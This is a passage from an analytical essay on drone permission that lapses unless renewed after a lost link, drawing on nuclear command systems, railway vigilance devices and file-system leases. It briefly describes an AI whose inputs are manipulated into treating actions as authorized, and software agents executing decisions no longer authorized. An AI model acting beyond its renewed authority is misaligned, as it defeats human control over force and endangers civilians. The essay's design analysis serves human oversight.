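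Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that the system was still in place, on lower alert.

### Who decides after contact is lost

| Arrangement | Who decides after contact is lost | What else must be true before a launch or attack | Nearest equivalent for a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber recall | Nobody; the crew turns back | No attack is allowed | Return with the weapon locked |
| Permissive action link | Nobody; the weapon stays locked | Someone must supply the code | Hold fire until a coded message arrives |
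| Eisenhower's delegation | A senior commander | An enemy attack of a listed kind | An officer near the front who can still reach the drone |
| Letter of last resort | The prime minister, in advance, unless the letter leaves it to the captain | Checks that the government is gone | Targets and conditions loaded before takeoff |
| Perimeter, according to Yarynich | A crew in a bunker | Activation, sensor readings and dead links | Software that alerts a surviving operator |
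| Perimeter, according to Korobushin | Software, after leaders activate it | Sensor readings | Software that starts an attack by itself |

None of these arrangements permits an attack solely because contact has been lost. A drone set to continue after losing its link does so without further evidence, and that setting at first seems more permissive than anything the nuclear powers are reported to have built.

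But the comparison fits only some drones. If an operator chose the target before the link failed, someone has already ordered the attack, and the drone resembles a missile that nobody can recall in flight. A drone that starts selecting targets when it loses contact is closer to Korobushin's version of Perimeter. The drone makes a new decision to use force, without a duty crew or independent evidence that the war has reached the stage its commanders had in mind.

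The share of attacks lost to the fail-safe default also differs. In the Air Force's tests, turning back without an order would have prevented 5% of the attacks. In the earlier example, where the drone holds fire and the enemy jams 80% of missions, it prevents 80%. The bomber precedent shows that a military can accept "no order, no attack" for its most important weapons, but the Air Force accepted it when it expected nearly every order to get through.

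### Whether drones need a guarantee of retaliation

A decapitating first strike tries to kill a country's leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they can respond. It is tempting only if it prevents most of the retaliation. Let *d* be the chance that the strike cuts off the leaders, and *r* the chance that forces without contact retaliate anyway. If the leaders would certainly retaliate when able to, and enough weapons survive, the chance of retaliation is:

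1 − *d* + *dr*

Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of cutting nuclear forces off from command. If the forces need an order to retaliate, the attacker faces only a 10% chance of retaliation. If they have a 50% chance of retaliating without an order, the overall chance rises to 55%. A fail-deadly arrangement can therefore deter without being certain to work. Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary, said he would not have retaliated if the choice had come to him, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008), but an attacker at the time could not have counted on that.

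This reasoning depends on the possibility that the order to retaliate will never come. A nuclear strike could destroy the government, the headquarters that would replace it and the country they were defending. If missiles destroy a drone force's control stations, other officers can usually take over within hours or days and respond with the remaining drones or other weapons. The enemy gains time, which may be valuable, but does not escape retaliation. The case for a fail-deadly default is therefore much weaker for most conventional drone forces than for nuclear forces.

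The case is stronger for a small country that expects an invasion across a strait or a border. If its defense depends on drones in the first six hours, an order that arrives on the second day is too late. The enemy might also destroy the drones on the ground before the order arrives. Conventional drones already create incentives to strike first in a crisis, and either possibility could strengthen those incentives.

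Commanders can also prepare for a decapitating strike by naming successors, hiding spare control stations and giving small units their own operators, who need a radio link of a few kilometers instead of a connection to the capital. These measures delegate authority to people in advance, and an operator who can still see the target can notice that a ceasefire has begun or that the vehicles ahead are ambulances. Arceneaux argued that delegation has its own dangers. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press, 2019) describes a related problem, that vulnerable command systems may lead nuclear states to take risky steps to protect their arsenals during a crisis. Making the command system harder to destroy reduces the need for such steps, and similar spending on drone control would also protect the people who renew the drones' authority to use force.

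### The cost of a false trigger

RAND lists three paths to an accidental nuclear war, including one in which the Dead Hand falsely indicates an attack. It analyzed them with fault trees, diagrams that break an accident into the failures that would have to combine to cause it.

Invented numbers can illustrate this for Perimeter as Yarynich described it. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 in 20 chance that leaders have switched the system on, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors then falsely report a nuclear explosion, a 1 in 100 chance that the links are also dead, and a 1 in 2 chance that the crew launches. If these are independent, the chance of a false launch is 1 in 4 million a year.

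Sensor errors and dead links may not be independent, because a heavy conventional attack near Moscow could shake the sensors and cut the cables at the same time. If the links are dead half the time when the sensors are wrong, the yearly chance of a mistaken launch rises to 1 in 80,000. If that launch would kill 100 million people, the average is 1,250 deaths a year.

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a day that continue their missions after losing contact. If 30% lose their link and 5% of those attack wrongly, there are 15 wrong attacks a day. If each kills two people, about 11,000 die in a year. One drone's mistake would kill far fewer people than a false nuclear launch, but drone mistakes could kill more in total because links fail every day, while Perimeter's conditions might never occur together.

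An army that sees its drones hitting the wrong vehicles can quickly change what they do by default when they lose contact, but after a false nuclear launch there may be nobody left to correct the system. An article on AI and nuclear command carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that good average performance is therefore not enough for nuclear systems, and that decision-makers need assurances about the worst case. Average performance is more useful for judging drones, provided the army finds out about the mistakes they make without a link.

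The United States had the parts for its own Perimeter, including command missiles and nuclear sensors, but never combined them because it feared an accident, according to an extract from Thompson's article posted by Xeno (2009). Soviet designers limited the same danger by keeping their system off until a crisis. A drone force could similarly hold fire by default in peacetime and switch to "continue" when war seems close. The order to switch would have to reach the drones before the enemy attacked their links, and after the crisis another order would have to reach every drone to cancel that setting.

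## What railway dead-man's and vigilance devices show

Railway dead-man's and vigilance devices let a train keep moving only while the driver holds a control or responds at intervals. Without them, a train whose driver collapsed would keep running at whatever power he last set. Railway engineers therefore need evidence that the driver is still there, whereas Perimeter's designers wanted evidence that a country's leaders were gone.

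### Holding a pedal and answering an alarm

A dead-man's control is a pedal or handle that the driver has to hold in position while the train is moving. If the driver lets go, the device cuts the power and applies the brakes. It has no timer, so it reacts almost at once. But it detects only pressure, which an object can supply as well as a person.

A vigilance device requires a new action from the driver at intervals. *Waterfall*, an Australian accident report from the NSW Ministry of Transport, describes the usual cycle. After a set time, the device shows a light, then sounds an alarm and finally applies the brakes. If the driver responds before the brakes apply, the cycle starts again.

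Germany's Sifa, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, combines the two ideas. In its common form, the driver holds down a pedal and must release it briefly at least once every 30 seconds. If he keeps it down for longer, a lamp lights, a warning sounds 2.5 seconds later, and the brakes come on after another 2.5 seconds. A dead weight on the pedal therefore triggers the brakes within 35 seconds.

The American version is called an alerter. Under the federal rule, 49 CFR 229.140, as FindLaw reproduced it in January 2025, a locomotive that leads a train at more than 25 miles an hour must have one, unless it falls under separate passenger rules. The time allowed between responses depends on speed:

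interval in seconds = 2,400 ÷ track speed in miles per hour

The interval is 40 seconds at 60 miles an hour and 80 seconds at 30. The train travels two-thirds of a mile in both cases, because the formula makes the interval inversely proportional to speed. The actual setting may differ from the formula by up to 10 seconds, so at 60 miles an hour the train may travel between half a mile and five-sixths of a mile. Below 20 miles an hour the interval is about two minutes.

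An alarm sounds when the interval runs out. Locomotives that entered service from June 2013 must also show a visual warning at least five seconds before the alarm. If the driver still does nothing, the brakes come on, and a loaded freight train may need another mile or more to stop.

### The Waterfall accident

On the morning of January 31, 2003, a four-car passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve about two kilometers south of Waterfall station, in New South Wales, and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. Railway Gazette reported 42 people injured.

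The train had left the station normally, then accelerated at full power and entered the curve at about 117 kilometers an hour, above the speed of about 110 at which trains overturn there. The ministry's investigators thought it highly probable that the driver, who had severely blocked arteries, had become incapacitated. A separate Special Commission of Inquiry found that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to Research Data Australia.

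The driver could satisfy the train's dead-man's control with either a twist handle or a pedal. The pedal had to stay in a middle position, and too little or too much pressure would trigger the brakes. The driver weighed about 118 kilograms, and the weight of his legs probably held the pedal in the middle after he collapsed.

Measurements on the crashed train and five similar controls help explain how. Pressing the pedal into position took 84 to 96 newtons, but keeping it there took only 39 to 54, roughly the weight of a 4-to-5.5-kilogram object. A limp leg therefore needed to apply only about half the force of a deliberate press. This difference between the two forces is an example of hysteresis, which can also help stop a drone from switching repeatedly between treating its radio link as lost and as restored.

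The investigators tested this explanation with three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight, who pretended to be unconscious in a train simulator. Someone heavier than 110 kilograms could hold the pedal with both feet without trying. One foot was enough if the legs were crossed. A knee wedged under the desk or a foot under the heater also worked. Tests in a moving train confirmed that the simulator was realistic.

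The railway had known about the problem for 14 years, but nobody had corrected it. In November 1988 an instructor reported that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer first replied that it could not reproduce the effect, then acknowledged in 1991 that it was theoretically possible with a driver heavier than 115 kilograms.

Some drivers also deliberately bypassed the pedal by wedging the stick of a signal flag between it and the desk. Investigators examined a random sample of 29 cars and found matching wear marks in all of them. In eight, someone had also applied a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, and the marks don't show how many drivers did this or how often. The investigators found no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had wedged the pedal. Drivers had complained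 of injuries resembling repetitive strain, which gave them a reason to want relief from the device.

### What a timer would have changed

The train had no vigilance device. The driver's last action was probably to apply full power, about 70 seconds before the train overturned. A study for the Special Commission concluded that a vigilance device like the one on some of the state's intercity trains would have prevented the accident.

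The margin could have been small with a different device. An American alerter set for that section's limit of 75 kilometers an hour would have sounded about 51 seconds after the driver's last action, or as late as 61 seconds within the permitted tolerance. That could have left nine seconds for the brakes to come on and slow the train. This might have been enough, because slowing by one meter per second every second takes 10 kilometers an hour off a train's speed in about three seconds. A Sifa would have triggered the brakes within 35 seconds of the driver's last release of the pedal.

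On other stretches of track, a train could reach a dangerous speed before even the shortest vigilance cycle ended. The NSW Ministry of Transport therefore did not regard a vigilance device as a completely reliable substitute for a dead-man's control. It recommended urgently correcting the pedals, tightening medical standards, and researching tamper-proof ways to monitor a driver's alertness continuously. It also told operators to make sure nobody could use equipment in the cab to defeat a safety device, deliberately or by accident.

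The Special Commission wanted every train to have at least two independent engineering defenses against a driver's incapacity, according to *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), a report by Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR. The defenses should be independent because otherwise one trick can defeat both. With independent defenses, a driver who holds down a pedal with a flagstick must still respond to an alarm.

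The commission also called for automatic train protection, which brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed. That recommendation was one of two still open in March 2018, more than 15 years after the accident. Automatic train protection could have slowed the train at Waterfall without detecting whether the driver was unconscious, asleep or reckless. Limits on where and when a drone may attack similarly apply whatever has happened to its operator.

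### Resetting the device by habit

At 60 miles an hour, an alerter can require a response 90 times an hour, or 720 times in an eight-hour shift. The American rule lists six actions besides pressing the button that can reset the timer, including moving the throttle, working the brakes and sounding the horn. At least three of the six must work at any given time. This spares a busy driver needless interruptions, but it also lets an almost automatic movement count as a sign of alertness. Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01* gave American inspectors guidance on requiring a manual reset in connection with the rule's horn provision.

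Drivers can also come to press the reset button by habit. Suppose a drowsy driver has a 90% chance of doing so in each cycle, independently of the other cycles. On average, his first miss comes in the tenth cycle. At 40 seconds a cycle, that takes almost seven minutes, and a train at 60 mph covers nearly seven miles before the alerter detects anything wrong. The real percentage would depend on the driver and the device.

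Under the same assumption, each reset is very weak evidence that the driver is alert. If 2% of drivers are drowsy at a given moment and alert drivers always respond, a single reset lowers the chance that this driver is drowsy only from 2% to 1.8%. A harder task would provide stronger evidence. If drowsy drivers completed it 25% of the time and alert ones 95% of the time, a correct response would lower the chance to about 0.5%. But an alert driver would then fail four or five times an hour, and each task would take some of his attention off the track.

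In a separate inquiry, the ATSB, which investigates transport accidents in Australia, warned that vigilance controls might be less effective on city railways because of the dense, closely spaced traffic and the demands on drivers. The inquiry also found that the weight of a lower leg can sometimes hold a foot pedal in position, even if the driver is incapacitated.

### Presence, attention and judgment

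A signal can be evidence that a person is present, is paying attention, or has judged the situation. These need to be proved separately, because a signal that is good evidence of presence may be little evidence of judgment.

| Signal | What it is meant to prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A pedal held in position | Someone is at the controls | A flagstick or a limp leg holds it |
| A button pressed after a warning | Someone is alert enough to respond | The driver presses it by habit |
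| A correct answer about what is ahead | Someone has looked at the situation | The person guesses, or looks without thinking about what to do |
| A decision to go on, with a reason that fits the present facts | Someone has judged the situation | The person copies an earlier reason or has false information |
| An automatic heartbeat from a command post | A computer is running and its messages are arriving | It continues after everyone has left |

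The guard at Waterfall rode at the other end of the train and could have applied the emergency brake. He told investigators that he did not realize the train was out of control until it failed to brake at the usual place, by which time it was too late.

The ministry suggested several reasons. The guard was probably very tired, and the train had already been running fast for 15 minutes before Waterfall. At least 37% of trains that month had exceeded the limit on the approach to the curve, so high speed there may have seemed normal to him. He also had no training in recognizing a train that was out of control, and the railway's culture discouraged some guards from challenging drivers. Even with a vigilance device at his end of the train, he might have responded to every alarm right up to the curve. His responses would have shown that he was awake, but not that he had checked the train's speed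 against the limit for the curve.

An automatic heartbeat is weaker evidence than the guard's response would have been. A command post's computer sends it just as regularly whether the commander still wants the attack, has changed his mind, has fallen asleep or is dead. Authentication doesn't help, because the computer holds the key and signs the messages by itself.

A signal is evidence of something only if it is more likely to arrive when that thing is true. A computer that sends heartbeats automatically sends them whether or not anyone is in the room, paying attention or exercising judgment, so they are not evidence of any of these. The computer has the same effect as a flagstick wedged against a dead-man's pedal, which keeps the pedal down without the driver.

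If the software sends a message only when a duty officer presses a button, the message is evidence that someone is present and perhaps awake. Renewing a weapon's lease would also be evidence of judgment only if a person had to supply something that depends on the current situation and that neither habit nor software could produce.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

A train can usually stop safely. If a vigilance device brakes by mistake, the passengers arrive late, but signals normally keep other trains at a distance. Railways can therefore accept frequent false alarms and short intervals between checks on the driver. A drone often has no equally safe way to stop, and locking its weapon by mistake may leave soldiers without support.

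Railway devices also face no enemy trying to jam them. The driver's response only has to travel from the controls to equipment on the same train, so if none arrives, probably either the driver did not respond or the device is faulty. With a drone, a jammer can block the operator's response even when the operator is present, attentive and sure that the attack should go ahead.

A train driver is on board, so he can see the track without a video link and may die with his passengers in a crash. A drone operator sees only what the sensors and the link deliver, and may suffer no physical harm if the drone attacks the wrong target.

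Some train drivers wedged down the dead-man's pedal even though it protected their own lives. A drone crew might have a stronger motive to automate its renewals, because a missed renewal could prevent an attack that its own side needed, while an unsupervised weapon would mainly endanger other people.

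## Authority that lapses unless it is renewed

A commander who calls off a strike often needs to know that the drone has stopped, because he is about to announce a ceasefire or send his own infantry past the target. If the link can lose messages, no procedure can guarantee that he will find out. Leases get around this because the drone is set in advance to stop if it receives no renewal, so the commander can withhold renewal and wait for the lease to expire.

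### The two generals problem

Two allied generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy army. They will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. One general proposes attacking at dawn. He won't attack until he knows his proposal arrived, so his ally sends a confirmation. But the ally won't attack until he knows the confirmation arrived. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber first formulated this puzzle in 1975, according to *The Two Generals' Problem*.

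No number of confirmations can guarantee that the two generals act together. Suppose some exchange of messages always worked, and take the shortest one. The enemy might capture the last messenger without the sender knowing, so the sender does the same thing whether or not the message arrives. Since the exchange always works, the other general must also do the same thing either way. The last message was then unnecessary, so a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. The generals can be sure of acting together only if they fixed the plan before they separated.

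*The Two Generals Problem* (Kuhn, 2015) replaces the generals with two computers that each start with a 0 or a 1 and must end with the same answer. The computers already work in step with each other, so good clocks alone do not remove the difficulty of agreeing.

Suppose the commander sends a stop order at 14:03. If the drone receives it, it locks its weapon and sends a confirmation. If no confirmation arrives, the commander can't tell whether the link lost the order or the confirmation. The drone can safely lock its weapon whether or not the confirmation gets through, but the commander has no guarantee that he will ever find out whether the weapon is locked.

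But the commander and the drone's designers can agree on a plan before takeoff, as the generals could have done. If permission to attack ends at 14:10 unless someone renews it, and no one does, then shortly after 14:10 the commander knows that the weapon is locked, even if he has received no message from the drone. Until then, he may not know whether it can still attack.

### Leases for shared files

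Gray and Cheriton developed this idea in *Leases* (1989) for computers that share files. A workstation works faster if it keeps its own copy of a file, but the copy goes out of date when someone changes the original on the server. The server therefore grants the workstation a lease. Until the lease ends, the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval.

In their example, the lease lasts 10 seconds. If the workstation needs the file again after 5 seconds, it uses its copy without contacting the server. After 10 seconds, it has to check with the server first. If someone wants to install a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If it can't reach one of them, it waits until that lease expires, so a crashed workstation or a broken cable can delay a change but can't cause an error.

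The Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss, used a method more like revocation. Its workstations could use their copies of files until the server notified them of a change. If the notice did not get through, a workstation could go on using an outdated copy. To limit this, workstations checked with the server every ten minutes.

For a weapon, the control station acts as the server and the drone as the workstation. The drone may attack while its lease lasts. A commander who wants to send infantry past the target first tries to contact the drone, and if he can't, he waits for the lease to expire.

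Unlike a commander, a file server controls what its lease protects, so nothing can change while the server waits for the lease to expire. A commander can hold back his infantry until a weapon's lease expires, and perhaps delay a ceasefire, but he can't hold back a civilian bus. A lease can therefore fully protect people whose movements he controls, but for everyone else it only limits how long they are in danger.

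### How long a weapon can still do harm

The commander needs to know how long to wait after the last renewal. Let *T* be the term of the lease and *e* the largest error rate of either side's clock. Let *F* be the longest time from irrevocable release to impact, such as the flight time of a missile that nobody can recall.

1. The drone asks for a renewal and notes the time on its own clock. The new term runs from this moment.
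2. The operator approves the request. Since the term has already begun, the drone has at most *T* left on its clock.
3. The drone's clock may run slow, so *T* seconds on that clock can take *T*(1 + *e*) seconds.
4. The commander's clock may run fast, so he has to let it count a further *Te* seconds to be safe.
5. The drone may release its weapon at the last moment of the lease, which adds *F*.

Counting from the last approval, the latest possible effect comes after about:

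*T*(1 + 2*e*) + *F*

Suppose the term is ten minutes, or 600 seconds, and each clock may be wrong by 50 parts per million, which is about four seconds a day. Clock error then adds 600 × 2 × 0.00005, or 0.06 seconds. A missile flying 9 kilometers at 300 meters a second adds 30 seconds. The commander therefore has to wait about ten and a half minutes, and better clocks would hardly shorten that. If the drone lays mines, *F* lasts as long as the mines do, and treaties set fixed terms for some mines.

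The software could instead block the release of a weapon unless the time left on the lease is longer than the weapon's flight time. The wait would then be about ten minutes, but the drone couldn't release a weapon in the last 30 seconds of each lease.

The bound depends on running the term from the drone's request. If a ten-minute term ran from receipt of the approval and an enemy delayed the approval by four minutes, the drone could attack until 14 minutes after the operator's decision. When the term runs from the request, any delay shortens the lease. An operator who studies the latest picture for 40 seconds before approving leaves 9 minutes and 20 seconds of a ten-minute lease, but only 20 seconds of a one-minute lease. Gray and Cheriton likewise subtracted message delay and an allowance for clock error from the holder's term. They noted that a lease too short to cover these is worse than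 none, because the server has to wait while the holder gains nothing.

Clock errors are dangerous only if the drone's clock runs slow, so that the weapon keeps its permission too long, or the commander's clock runs fast, so that he sends his infantry in too early. The opposite errors just waste time. Neither clock has to show the correct time of day as long as both run at nearly the right rate, so a drone can time its lease without satellites. If the drone's computer restarts in flight and loses track of how much time has passed, it should treat the lease as over.

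A lease makes the most difference on long missions. At the cancellation rate assumed earlier, a commander has a 26% chance of wanting to cancel during a six-hour search. If the link fails at the start and the drone has a fresh ten-minute lease, the chance that the commander wants to cancel while the drone can still attack is under 1%.

### What a lease costs when messages fail

A lease lapses if every attempt to renew it fails. Suppose a control station makes one attempt a minute and the drone holds a ten-minute lease, so ten failures in a row end it. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the success rate is 10%, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one successful renewal is enough to unlock the weapon, these are also the chances that it will be locked when the drone reaches its target at a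 random moment. Over an hour of flight, the chance of at least one lapse is about 39% with the 30% success rate and 99% with the 10% rate.

The table gives the same calculation for other terms, with one attempt a minute and a missile flight of 30 seconds.

| Term | Latest effect after the last approval | Chance of lapse, 30% success | Chance of lapse, 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 70% | 90% |
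| 5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 17% | 59% |
| 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 3% | 35% |
| 30 minutes | 30.5 minutes | 0.002% | 4% |
| 60 minutes | 60.5 minutes | Almost zero | 0.2% |

More frequent renewal attempts help against random losses. If the station tries every ten seconds and only 10% of attempts succeed, a ten-minute lease has a 0.2% chance of lapsing. But interference comes in bursts, so real links will do worse than these figures, and under continuous jamming the lease will lapse however often the station tries.

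Gray and Cheriton found that short leases add little overhead. On their file system, a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies correct to about a tenth of what checking every time required, and longer leases saved little more. But they assumed that failures were too rare to matter much. On a battlefield where failures are common, a short lease can make a drone much less useful.

Jamming makes a lease lapse only if it blocks renewal until the lease runs out. At 30 meters a second, a drone can fly 18 kilometers on a ten-minute lease. If a jammer with a range of 5 kilometers stands next to the target, the drone needs less than three minutes to cross the jammed area, so a lease renewed just before it enters will last until it reaches the target. A jammed zone 25 kilometers deep takes about 14 minutes to cross, so a ten-minute lease would lapse on the way.

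Planners could therefore set the term to the time needed to cross the area they expect to be jammed. For a single local jammer, this means a few minutes without human control, which many commanders might accept. For a deep zone of jamming, it means 15 minutes or more, and the enemy can force planners to reconsider the term by moving its jammers further out.

### Genuine and current renewals

An enemy who could forge renewals could keep a drone attacking after its owners wanted it to stop, so the drone has to check who sent each one. If the drone and the control station share a secret key, the station can use it to compute a short code from each message, and the drone can repeat the calculation to check the code. But an enemy who captures the drone may extract the key, and could then send renewals to every other drone that uses it. Digital signatures avoid this because the station signs with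 a private key that never leaves it, and the drones carry only a public key, which can check signatures but not make them. A typical modern signature is 64 bytes long, which takes about a hundredth of a second to send at 50 kilobits a second.

The signature has to cover the whole permission, including the drone's identity, the target or area, the permitted actions and the time limit. Otherwise an enemy could record a renewal meant for a drone over an ammunition depot and send it to a different drone over a town.

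A recorded message still has a valid signature. To reject old messages, the drone can put a new random number in each request and accept only a reply that contains that number. A replayed reply contains the number from an earlier request, so the drone rejects it.

If the drone set its lease clock from satellite signals, someone who spoofed those signals to turn the clock back an hour could extend the drone's permission by an hour. The lease should therefore run on an internal timer that no radio signal can turn back. Extreme heat or cold can also make a timer drift, so designers have to measure *e* under the conditions the drone will meet.

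To request renewal, a drone has to transmit, which can reveal its position. Both the request and the reply also have to get through. If each message has a 30% chance of arriving, the exchange has a 9% chance of succeeding, and a ten-minute lease has a 39% chance of lapsing, compared with 3% when only one message has to arrive.

If the control station broadcasts renewals, a drone can receive them without transmitting. Gray and Cheriton used broadcast renewals for standard system files, which many people read and hardly anyone changes. The server regularly sent all the workstations an extension of their leases. To change a file, it left that file's lease out of the next extension and waited for the lease to expire. A control station could renew the leases of 40 drones with one repeated message and stop any one of them by leaving it out of the message. Drones could also pass the renewals on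 to one another.

If the drone doesn't request a renewal, it has no starting time of its own to count from, so each renewal has to state when it expires. The two clocks must then show the same time as well as run at the same rate. If the crew matches them before takeoff and each may drift by 50 parts per million, they can differ by up to 2.2 seconds after six hours, so the commander adds that to his wait. An enemy who blocks a renewal sent at 14:00 and delivers a recording of it at 14:08 gains little, because the permission still ends at 14:10.

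The commander also can't tell whether the drone has received a broadcast. He doesn't need to know this to calculate how long to wait, because he already assumes that the last renewal arrived. But he also learns nothing about what the drone can see, so he has less information when deciding whether to renew its authority. A drone might send pictures and request renewals while its position is no secret, then only listen for broadcasts when it gets close to the enemy.

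### Certificates and revocation lists

An enemy can also capture a control station. Each station can carry a certificate, a statement signed by headquarters that the station's key is valid. After a capture, headquarters has to make the drones stop trusting that key.

One method is to send out a revocation list, which names the certificates that headquarters has canceled. If the drone hasn't received a recent list, it can either keep accepting renewals from the captured station or reject all renewals until a new list arrives. If it rejects them, the list works like a lease, because the drone's permission depends on regular messages from headquarters.

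Headquarters can instead issue control stations certificates that soon expire. If the enemy captures a station at 14:00 and its certificate expires at 18:00, the station can approve renewals until then, and the last ten-minute lease ends at 18:10. This method is slow, but it works even if headquarters can't reach any drones. Most of the extra traffic runs between headquarters and the control stations, often over cables that a jammer can't block.

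A revocation list may stop a captured station within seconds if the message gets through. An army could use the list for speed and short-lived certificates to limit the damage when the list doesn't arrive.

### Permissions that lapse in stages

Different permissions need to last for different lengths of time, because a drone would crash if its permission to fly lapsed. The more harm an action can do, and the faster the facts that justify it change, the sooner its permission should lapse. The durations in this table are invented.

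| Permission | Term | After it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Attack anything that fits an approved class | 2 minutes | The drone may attack only a target that a person has chosen |
| Attack a fixed target that a person has chosen | 10 minutes | The weapon locks |
| Observe and track | 2 hours | The drone heads for its landing place |
| Fly and land | No limit | This permission does not lapse |

If a drone's authority was last renewed at 14:00, it loses permission to pick trucks out of traffic at 14:02, to strike a bridge at 14:10 and to watch the road at 16:00. This scheme adds a timetable to the degraded-mode floor that Burak Oktenli proposed for the Modern War Institute. The timetable matters because a commander can change his mind while the drone's sensors are working perfectly.

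*Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, by Yin, Alvisi and colleagues, describes "volume leases", which give a computer a long lease on each file and a short one on the whole group of files. The computer needs both leases to use its copy of a file. In a simulation based on web traffic, this cut the servers' message traffic by 40% compared with ordinary leases. A drone could similarly need one lease on its target and another on the whole operation. Headquarters could then stop every attack at once by not renewing the operation's lease.

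The lock also has to be out of reach of the drone's other software. In a second 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argued that a mechanism outside the AI should decide whether an action is authorized. An enemy who can manipulate an AI model's inputs can often change which actions it treats as authorized. A separate chip could hold the timer and the public key and connect power to the weapon only while a lease is valid, so an AI that was wrong about its permissions still couldn't fire without one.

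### Who should renew

The operator usually has the best view of the target, while headquarters hears first about a ceasefire. If the target and the operation have separate leases, the operator can renew the lease on the target and headquarters can renew the lease on the operation.

If a renewal has to reflect somebody's judgment, it takes that person's time. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each renewal and does nothing else can manage 20 drones with ten-minute leases, or ten drones with five-minute leases. An army that wants one person to control 50 drones will be tempted to lengthen the leases, renew whole groups at once or let software renew them.

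Computers can renew leases with almost no extra network traffic. *An Analytical Study of Opportunistic Lease Renewal* (Burns, Rees and Long, 2001) describes a system in which ordinary messages also serve as renewals, so leases can be 50 times shorter if renewing takes up 1% of network traffic. A control station could likewise count each steering command as a renewal. But that would show only that somebody was steering, and people can respond out of habit, as they do on railways.

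Armies may also want several people to agree before a drone uses force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for designated kinds of attack, several officers' separately managed systems must each allow the use of force. Each system contributes a share of a credential, and the drone can act only when enough shares are combined, so one compromised component can't authorize an attack by itself.

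Choosing how many officers must agree is a small version of the always/never problem in nuclear command. Suppose each officer independently has an 80% chance of being available and a 1% chance of being disloyal or having lost his key to the enemy.

| Rule | Chance that enough officers are available | Chance that disloyal officers or stolen keys are enough |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 80% | 1% |
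| Both of two | 64% | 0.01% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 0.03% |
| All three | 51% | 0.0001% |

Requiring any two of three officers to approve a renewal is better on both counts than relying on a single officer. It doesn't have to make the drone easier to jam, because the officers can combine their shares over a cable and send one renewal by radio. The figures are too optimistic if the officers share a bunker, since one missile could kill all three, or if they take orders from the same disloyal superior.

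### Replacing a renewer who has been killed

If nobody can take over from the person who renews the drones' authority to use force, killing him will disarm every drone he controls within one renewal period. So commanders should name successors before the mission and load the successors' public keys onto the drones.

Letting successors renew the lease also makes it harder for a commander to stop an attack by staying silent. Suppose a colonel stops renewing a drone's lease to end an attack. His deputy, in another bunker, hears nothing, concludes that the colonel is dead and renews the lease. The drone accepts the renewal because the deputy's key is valid.

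The colonel should therefore also tell his deputies that he is stopping, but this message may not arrive either. It would be safer if the drone accepted a successor's renewals only after he had a certificate from a higher headquarters. If the certificate doesn't arrive, the weapon stays locked even when the colonel really is dead and his side needs the attack. A deputy could also wait until the old lease has lapsed and then make a fresh decision about each target, which at least prevents him from extending an attack merely because he heard nothing from the colonel.

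A new commander may not know which leases his predecessor granted. A file server has the same problem when it restarts after a crash. Gray and Cheriton solved it by having the server record the longest term it had ever granted and delay all changes for that long after restarting. If the commander wants to send infantry forward, he can likewise assume that every drone received a full lease just before his predecessor died, and wait for that lease to expire. This works only if the army has set a maximum term that everyone knows.

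### What a lease cannot stop

A lease doesn't stop a person from renewing it when he shouldn't. A disloyal officer with a valid key can keep a drone attacking for as long as it has fuel, and requiring a second officer helps only if that officer is loyal and pays attention. An honest officer may also renew because the video is false, or because his headquarters hasn't told him about a ceasefire.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* considers failures of this kind, in which authority breaks down even though nobody has hacked the system and every part works as designed. Fernandez (2026) argues in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* that autonomous software fails not only when it makes wrong decisions but also when it carries out decisions that are no longer authorized. Both concern software agents in general rather than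 weapons, but their point also applies to a drone with a valid signature, a correct clock and eight minutes left on its lease when a ceasefire begins.

A lease also doesn't prevent mistakes made before it expires. If the software confuses a bus with a truck two minutes after a renewal, the lease still allows the attack. Someone with physical access to the drone may also be able to bypass the timer. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (Scientific American, 2014), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain favored remote shut-off devices for exported weapons, but warned that governments might transfer more weapons because they trusted the switches, which would leave the world worse off if the switches were easy to get around. An army that trusts its leases may likewise send armed drones where it would otherwise not have risked them.

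### Proposals and the evidence of military use

No public source appears to describe an armed system in service that loses its permission to attack unless that permission is renewed. This is weak evidence that none exists, since armies rarely publish how their weapons' software handles permissions. Specialists told AFP in 2011 that there was no sign of remote kill switches in any weapons except nuclear ones, according to DefenceTalk. That report is old and concerns disabling weapons remotely rather than permission that expires.

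The idea is more than a decade old. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) proposed that an autonomous weapon should process a continuous series of coded keys for a specific target until it had neutralized the target or aborted the attack. After an override, the weapon would have to wait for a new key. The same year, a Slashdot post about Zittrain's proposal suggested that a tank might need a digitally signed code from its owner's government about every six months, typed in or received by satellite.

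Six months is far too long to stop a particular attack, but the purpose was to keep exported tanks from working for whoever captured them. A code that a crew can type twice a year is also almost impossible to jam. In *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Popular Science asked Zittrain how the signal would reach a battlefield, and he pointed to the secure links already used to control drones from thousands of miles away, which enemies now jam.

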